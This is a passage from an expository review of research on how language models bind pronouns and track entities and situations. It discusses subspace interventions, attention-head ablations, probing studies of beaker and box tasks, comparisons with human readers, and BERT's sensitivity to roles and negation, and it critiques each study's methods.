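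The researchers found separate subspaces (sets of directions) for the three mechanisms, at various depths in the networks. The binding and stereotype subspaces overlapped, and the recency subspace was more distinct.

Unlike the layer-wise swaps in ALBERT, this method tests a specific prediction about what a vector represents. But the search is very flexible. A rotation of a running vector of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 8B, has about 8.4 million adjustable quantities. RUFF has only 60 occupations and a limited stock of sentence templates, so held-out items can closely resemble training items. The controls for learned interventions (unrelated answers and entirely new vocabulary) would be useful here.

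### How much binding adds

To find out how the mechanisms combine, the researchers predicted each model's answers from a simple mixture. Let $g$, $r$ and $s$ be the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype favour in an item. The score of a possible answer $a$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = w_G\,[a=g] + w_R[r]\,[a=r] + w_S[s]\,[a=s]$$

Each bracketed equation is 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ are fitted to the model's behaviour. The mixture matched the models' answer distributions with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, and leaving out binding hardly changed the similarity. The table shows five of the ten models, with their accuracy on items with one distractor.

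| Model | All three mechanisms | Without binding | Binding only | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 42.8 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.864 | 82.0 |

The researchers draw two conclusions that are too strong: the three mechanisms account for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, and binding contributes little and sometimes adds noise.

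The similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This similarity is high even for poor predictions. If a model chose the three pronouns 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a prediction of one third each would score 0.92, so the figures are not percentages of answers explained.

The comparison also puts binding at a disadvantage. Binding has one weight, while recency and stereotype each have three, one per pronoun, which can absorb a model's general tendency to choose "he" or avoid "they". The "stereotype" is often only such a tendency. Without context, OLMo-2 1B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and receptionist, and OLMo-2 7B chose "she" for all but five.

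A mixture with all three mechanisms can always set binding's weight to zero, which turns it into the mixture without binding. If the full mixture still fits OLMo-2 13B worse, the cause must be how the researchers fitted or tested it, rather than the supposed noise from binding itself.

Accuracy is the best evidence that binding matters. With one distractor, the latest pronoun is always wrong, which leaves two possible answers. RUFF balances its pronouns across occupations, so the stereotype doesn't help a model choose between them. A model that used only recency and stereotype could therefore be right at most about half the time, even if it had learned to avoid the latest pronoun. Qwen2.5 72B was right 82% of the time and did about equally well on all three pronouns. It must have used binding or something that gives the same answer, such as the position of the first pronoun. A measure of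 fit that barely falls when binding is removed isn't sensitive enough to show this.

### Removing attention heads

The researchers also looked for the attention heads behind each mechanism. They wrote short texts about a technician and a customer and switched the order of the two people. One set of texts was meant to find heads that copy the technician's pronoun, and another to find heads that copy the latest pronoun, whoever it belongs to. They ranked the heads by the effect of swapping their outputs between the two orders, then set the top heads' outputs to zero on 50 new texts.

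| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 11 | 94 | 16 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 | 80 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 88 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 98 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 100 | 96 |

The selected heads are those for the technician's own pronoun. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, so the OLMo and Qwen models depend heavily on a few heads. With the selected heads removed, the two OLMo models fell well below the 33% accuracy expected from guessing among three pronouns, which suggests that they followed another cue instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the selected heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

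It isn't clear that these heads carry binding. In the published example, the technician is "he", which is also the pronoun most of the models choose for a technician when there is no context. The researchers think that binding and stereotype share these heads. Texts in which the technician is "she" would help separate binding from stereotype.

The researchers found no small set of heads responsible for repeating the latest pronoun. OLMo-2 1B's accuracy fell from 80% to 44% only after they removed 72 heads, and removing random heads lowered it by 22 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing one head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. They take this as a sign that heads that repeat the latest pronoun had been overriding the correct answer, which would mean the model had the right information all along. But in their published example of these texts, the latest pronoun is also the correct one, so it is hard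 to see why a head that copies it would lower accuracy. And if a single head makes such a difference, recency isn't spread over many heads in every model.

None of this carries over directly to BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT, because all ten models are decoder-only. The researchers limit their findings to that class and note that masked models show very different patterns on RUFF. Gautam and colleagues suggest that masked models score better partly because they can relate the two mentions of the accountant in both directions. Distributed alignment search would work on a masked model with little change, with the intervention at the gap. It could show whether BERT-large returns to "his" because it has lost the accountant's pronoun or because a stronger preference overrides it.

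### Reasoning models

FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, did worse when Gautam and colleagues asked it to think step by step than when it answered directly, even though writing out the steps might help a model keep two people apart. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) tested six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Gautam compared each with the model it was made from on six sets of pronoun problems, including RUFF with no distractor and with one.

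Accuracy rose significantly on all six sets, by an average of 31% in relative terms. Most of the models still scored only just above chance on the sets where Gautam could calculate chance. For RUFF with one distractor, chance is the accuracy expected from picking at random between the correct pronoun and the distractor's.

Some of the gain came from learning to follow instructions. Five of the six original models had no instruction tuning and often gave incomplete or ambiguous answers. The sixth, Llama 70B, was instruction-tuned, and reasoning training made it worse on RUFF without distractors. Among the Qwen models, ordinary instruction tuning generally improved pronoun fidelity more than reasoning training did, but reasoning training helped more on problems about who a pronoun refers to.

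Gautam also read the reasoning behind 116 answers that had changed from wrong to right and found 78% of it plausible. Some of the reasoning relied on gender stereotypes about names and occupations, or on which person was the grammatical subject, so the cues that compete inside the smaller models also appear in written reasoning. The fine-tuned models date from early 2025, and neither this study nor the German one tested a leading model from late 2026.

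## Whether language models track entities and events across a passage

A model can reuse "her" for an accountant by copying a word already in the text, and it can resolve a Winograd pronoun with a single inference about a phone call. Neither task requires much of a situation model. Yamakoshi and colleagues raise this doubt about their own results and connect it to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Nobody can list every property of everything in the world and how each one relates to the others, so any reader has to ignore nearly all of them. Because resolving one pronoun shows so little about what else a model represents, Yamakoshi and colleagues recommend moving to tasks that require richer interpretations.

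### What a stronger test has to require

Suppose a text describes a chest that contains only an old key, and then adds "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't state this. This example, from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), has most of what a stronger test needs. A model can't copy the answer from the text, and because the situation changes, a model that uses only the opening description will be wrong. The example also allows several questions, such as where the key is, what the chest contains, and whether anyone could take an apple out of it. With a single question, a model may be right only because it has a bias that happens to favour the correct answer.

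Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, add conditions that block particular shortcuts. The final state shouldn't be typical, since eggs often end up in a bowl whatever the recipe, and no single word should be enough to identify it. If the model gets solved examples, they should share little vocabulary with the test, and the model shouldn't be able to pass by filling new words into an old template.

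### Beakers in BART and T5

Li and colleagues studied two encoder–decoder models, BART and T5. The encoder processes the whole input in both directions, as BERT does, and the decoder then generates text one word at a time. In the main task, a passage describes the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers fine-tuned both models to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's current contents from the encoder's vectors at the words that first described that beaker. Those words give the old contents, so any information about the new contents must come from the later instructions.

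| Source of the prediction | BART, % of beakers right | T5, % of beakers right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the fine-tuned model | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Probe on the model without fine-tuning | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 62.7 |

Kim and Schuster found that nearly all of this modest apparent success came from easy cases. In 62.7% of cases the beaker still had its original contents. In another 24.9% it had become empty, often after an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which gives the result regardless of what the beaker held. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in 3.1% of the rest. They leave open whether the models or the set-up caused the failure. A linear probe that reads a few positions could miss information stored elsewhere or in another form.

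A second task, based on a text adventure game, has a similar problem. The probe on T5 got 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects right, but always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 88.5%.

Li and colleagues also ran a causal experiment, again in the encoder:

1. Encode a text in which an instruction drains the first beaker.
2. Encode a text with the same opening in which an instruction drains the second beaker instead.
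3. Replace the second beaker's vectors in the first encoding with those from the second.
4. Let the decoder generate the next instruction, and check whether it makes sense if both beakers are empty.

Neither text describes two empty beakers, so the predicted behaviour is one that neither text produces alone. The swaps in ALBERT did not test a prediction of this kind. With the combined vectors, 75.4% of T5's instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings. For BART, the share was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

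Kim and Schuster object that the second beaker's vectors always came from a text in which it was drained, so the vectors may carry only the effect of the word "drain" and not a representation of the beaker's contents. The experiment would be much stronger if the text included an instruction to pour the second beaker into the third and the third beaker's vectors were then swapped, because the third beaker's contents would depend on what both beakers held before.

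### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a replacement test. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 random operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". No operation simply empties a box, and Kim and Schuster score boxes whose contents changed separately from boxes whose contents didn't.

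GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and two Flan-T5 models (T5 models that Google had trained to follow instructions) mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5 did better, listing a box's contents exactly in more than 25% of cases even after seven operations on that box. Every GPT-3.5 version that Kim and Schuster tested had been trained on a lot of computer code, and each outperformed the GPT-3 versions, which had not. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the test to open decoder-only models and also found that training on code helped.

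An ordinary T5 model fine-tuned on the boxes task became nearly perfect at it. When its training examples had at most two operations, it was still right more than 45% of the time on longer sequences. When the training examples also used different wording from the test, it no longer beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned with the box. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes training on labelled states as the usual approach in this field. Success after such training shows that a network can learn the task, but not that it had already learned it from predicting words.

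### Keeping a state or finding the answer when asked

Suppose a text describes someone putting a peach in Box 1, adding a watch and then removing the peach. A language model could keep a record of the box's contents and update it after each sentence: the peach, then the peach and the watch, then only the watch. It could also wait until it is asked what is in the box, then collect every object that was put there and cross out any that were removed. Both methods give the right answer, so accuracy on such texts can't distinguish them.

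Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for the difference inside decoder-only models, mainly CodeLlama 13B. They trained two kinds of probe on the running vector at the last word of the question. The first kind predicted which of the seven boxes an object was in, or that it was in none. For objects mentioned in the text, it was right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. The second kind predicted only whether an object was in the box the question asked about, and was right almost 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. On a scale from chance to a perfect score, the first kind got at most about a fifth of the way and the second about four fifths.

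A probe on one vector would miss a full record if it were spread over many positions, so Tang and colleagues also looked at the words describing each operation. They couldn't read the updated contents of the affected boxes there either.

A box's earlier contents and its final contents became readable at around the same layers. If the model worked through the changes one by one after the question arrived, the earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant objects in parallel.

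CodeLlama seems to mark an object as removed. When the researchers erased this mark from the vector at the object's name, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number did not have this effect. The mark therefore makes the object a less likely answer for every box, not only for the one it came from. The effect on other boxes doesn't matter in the original task, because each object occurs only once and never comes back after removal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which it should matter, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

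| Text | Question | CodeLlama 13B, % wrong | Llama 3.1 70B, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

The text about the hat is a poor test, because a sensible reader might assume the writer meant Box 3. The text about the pills is fairer, and both models often fail it. The larger model almost never fails on the text about the peach, so it can't rely only on a mark that suppresses an object everywhere. Erasing the mark in CodeLlama brought back the missing object in 73% of the failures on the pills text but only 24% of those on the peach text, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

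Waiting for the question isn't in itself evidence against a situation model, because the frame problem requires any reader to be selective, and waiting is one way to do that. The failures with pills are stronger evidence against one, because they show that the model doesn't reliably connect a removal to the place where it happened.

### Several questions about one scene

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, come closest to checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In one scene, David puts wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge, and David comes back to get it. Such scenes originally tested whether a reader can predict that David will look in the garage. The researchers added questions about the facts: where the wine was at the start, where it was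 at the end, who put it in the garage and who moved it to the fridge. They asked these questions about 192 passages, at many points in the training of decoder-only models from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families.

The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, generally learned to answer factual questions before questions about beliefs. It was good at saying where the object was and who moved it. But when asked who had originally put the wine in the garage, it favoured Marta, who had moved the wine, over the person who had stored it. This makes its success on the question of who moved the wine much less impressive, because a model that always answered "Marta" would also get that question right.

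The model's answers about beliefs are also inconsistent. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it ranked "garage" above "fridge", although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge. It made the same mistake about David in scenes where he had watched the move. The word "thinks" evidently biases the model towards the old location, which may be much of the reason it answers correctly when David's belief is false.

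Rivière and colleagues describe the model's situation representations as partly coherent. But the 192 passages come from only 12 templates, so a few unusual templates could strongly influence the results.

### A comparison with human readers

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the boxes task resembles a logic puzzle more than ordinary reading. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room and asked where an object ended up. The easiest stories had one object and one location, and the hardest for people had three of each. The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

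People's accuracy fell from 87.2% on the easiest stories to 65.0% on the hardest when they had to name the location themselves, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two answers. The object's position in the story made no significant difference, so the decline seems to come from the number of things to track rather than from how long ago the story mentioned the object.

For the smaller models, the researchers compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty.

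Two controls tested whether the models only associate objects with likely places. One replaced the objects with invented words such as "rint". In the other, the character tidied away unlikely things such as a squid, a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, although the models assigned the altered stories much lower probabilities. This is good evidence that the models do not rely only on associations between objects and places.

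A model could answer the questions about the published stories without tracking the object, because the stories always state where it ends up. For example, one story says "She moved the key from the blue basket to the modern box." To locate the key, a model only has to find the last sentence that mentions it and take the location it was moved to. A stronger test would first need stories that leave the final location for the reader to infer.

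The published continuations for the two easiest levels also contain a clue to the correct answer. In one story, a wallet goes from a bag to a box. In the correct continuation, Emma takes it from the box and puts it in the bag, and in the incorrect one she takes it from the bag and puts it in a basket. The story hasn't mentioned a basket, so a model that assigns higher probability to repeated words would rate the correct continuation as more likely. The examples for the harder levels don't have this imbalance.

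The claim that models exceed people also depends on the test conditions. People read the story first and then answered, while a transformer can attend to the whole story as it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text. People also got about one in eight of the easiest questions wrong, probably more because of lapses of attention than because of any limit on their situation models.

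### Who did what to whom in BERT

None of these five studies of entity tracking tested BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT. The closest evidence on masked models concerns single events. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took sentences from human reading experiments, including pairs that swap two people's roles. One sentence reads "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ____", and the other swaps "customer" and "waitress". "Served" fits only the first. Both sentences contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order would give "served" the same probability in both. The table shows the results for 88 sentences, in percent.

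| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Verb more probable in the sentence it fits | 75.0 | 86.4 |
| More probable by at least 0.01 | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| People's preferred verb among the model's top five | 27.3 | 37.5 |
| The same, with "one" replacing the first noun of the event | 26.1 | 18.2 |
| The same, with "other" replacing the second | 22.7 | 21.6 |

Both models respond to the roles, but usually only slightly. The share of people who chose a given verb differed by an average of 23 percentage points between the two sentences. BERT-large gave "served" a probability 0.6 higher in the sentence where it fits, but "served" was still its first choice in the other one.

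The last two rows are the most relevant to situation models. "The waitress had" makes "served" likely, so a model could get the order right from the nearest noun alone. BERT-base may do this, since replacing either noun hardly affects its score. The same replacements cut BERT-large's score by nearly half, so it apparently combines the two participants, which even a minimal representation of the event requires.

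BERT is less successful when it has to use a situation described in one sentence to predict a word in the next. In another of Ettinger's tests, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from a neighbour. BERT-large's top five predictions were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". Its top five included the expected word for 18 of 34 such passages (53%). Shuffling the words of the first sentence lowered this to 39%, so BERT-large uses more than the individual words. Many of the passages it still got right after shuffling contain a word such as "touchdown", which is enough to suggest football.

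BERT does even worse on negation. After "A robin is not a", both BERT models gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree", and they made the same kind of mistake on all the simple negative sentences. Tracking a removal also requires a model to stop predicting a word it has just encountered, so BERT may also do poorly on a task like the boxes. Not every masked model fails this way. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave Ettinger's tests to 17 models and found that only BERT and a compressed version of it scored zero on these sentences. RoBERTa-large was generally the strongest model across the tests, although they warn that such small test sets have little statistical power.

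Masked models do better when grammar alone determines the roles. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) taught BERT, RoBERTa and a compressed BERT invented words such as "thax", either as the thing given or as the recipient. It then tested whether the models put the word in the right place in other sentences with "give", including passive ones. In every condition, BERT did so in at least 95% of cases and RoBERTa in at least 79%. A model that passes can tell the gift from the recipient by position, which is useful for building a situation model, but the test doesn't measure whether the model tracks who has the gift afterwards.

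Language models may also encode who did what to whom without that information having much influence on their overall representation of a sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the overall similarity of two sentences' representations in four language models reflected syntax and not whether the same person acted in both, whereas people's similarity judgments did reflect who did what. Some of the models' attention heads nevertheless encoded the roles reliably, whatever the syntax.

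### How far the other results apply to BERT and RoBERTa

The experiments on BART and T5 are the most relevant to masked models, because their encoders also use the words on both sides of each position and were trained by restoring missing text. According to Lialin and colleagues, BART was also trained on the same text as RoBERTa. But the causal experiment used models that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on the beaker task, in which the encoder feeds a decoder that writes the next instruction. RoBERTa has no decoder and was not fine-tuned on this task.

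The decoder-only results apply less directly to BERT. In CodeLlama, the vectors for the operations can't depend on a question that comes later, so what the model computes before the question is clearly separate from what it computes after. In BERT, every position can attend to the question from the first layer on, so an experimenter would have to leave the question out and examine the vectors for the passage alone to find out whether BERT updates a situation without being prompted. The models also differ greatly in size and training data, so success in a 70-billion-parameter model is no reason to expect it in BERT-large.

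A direct test on masked models could be quite small. One item could be "The key is in the box and the coin is in the drawer. Paul swaps them. The key is now in the ____." The answer is "drawer", although the text never puts the key there. Replacing "swaps" with "polishes" changes the answer to "box". A second version would ask about the coin, and a model would get credit only for answering both questions correctly with both verbs. Because the "swaps" and "polishes" passages differ in one word, the interchange interventions that work on the Winograd pairs would also work on them.

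A model might still pass by learning that "swaps" means choosing the other place. Adding "Then he swaps them again" would reveal this shortcut, because the second swap returns the key to the box.
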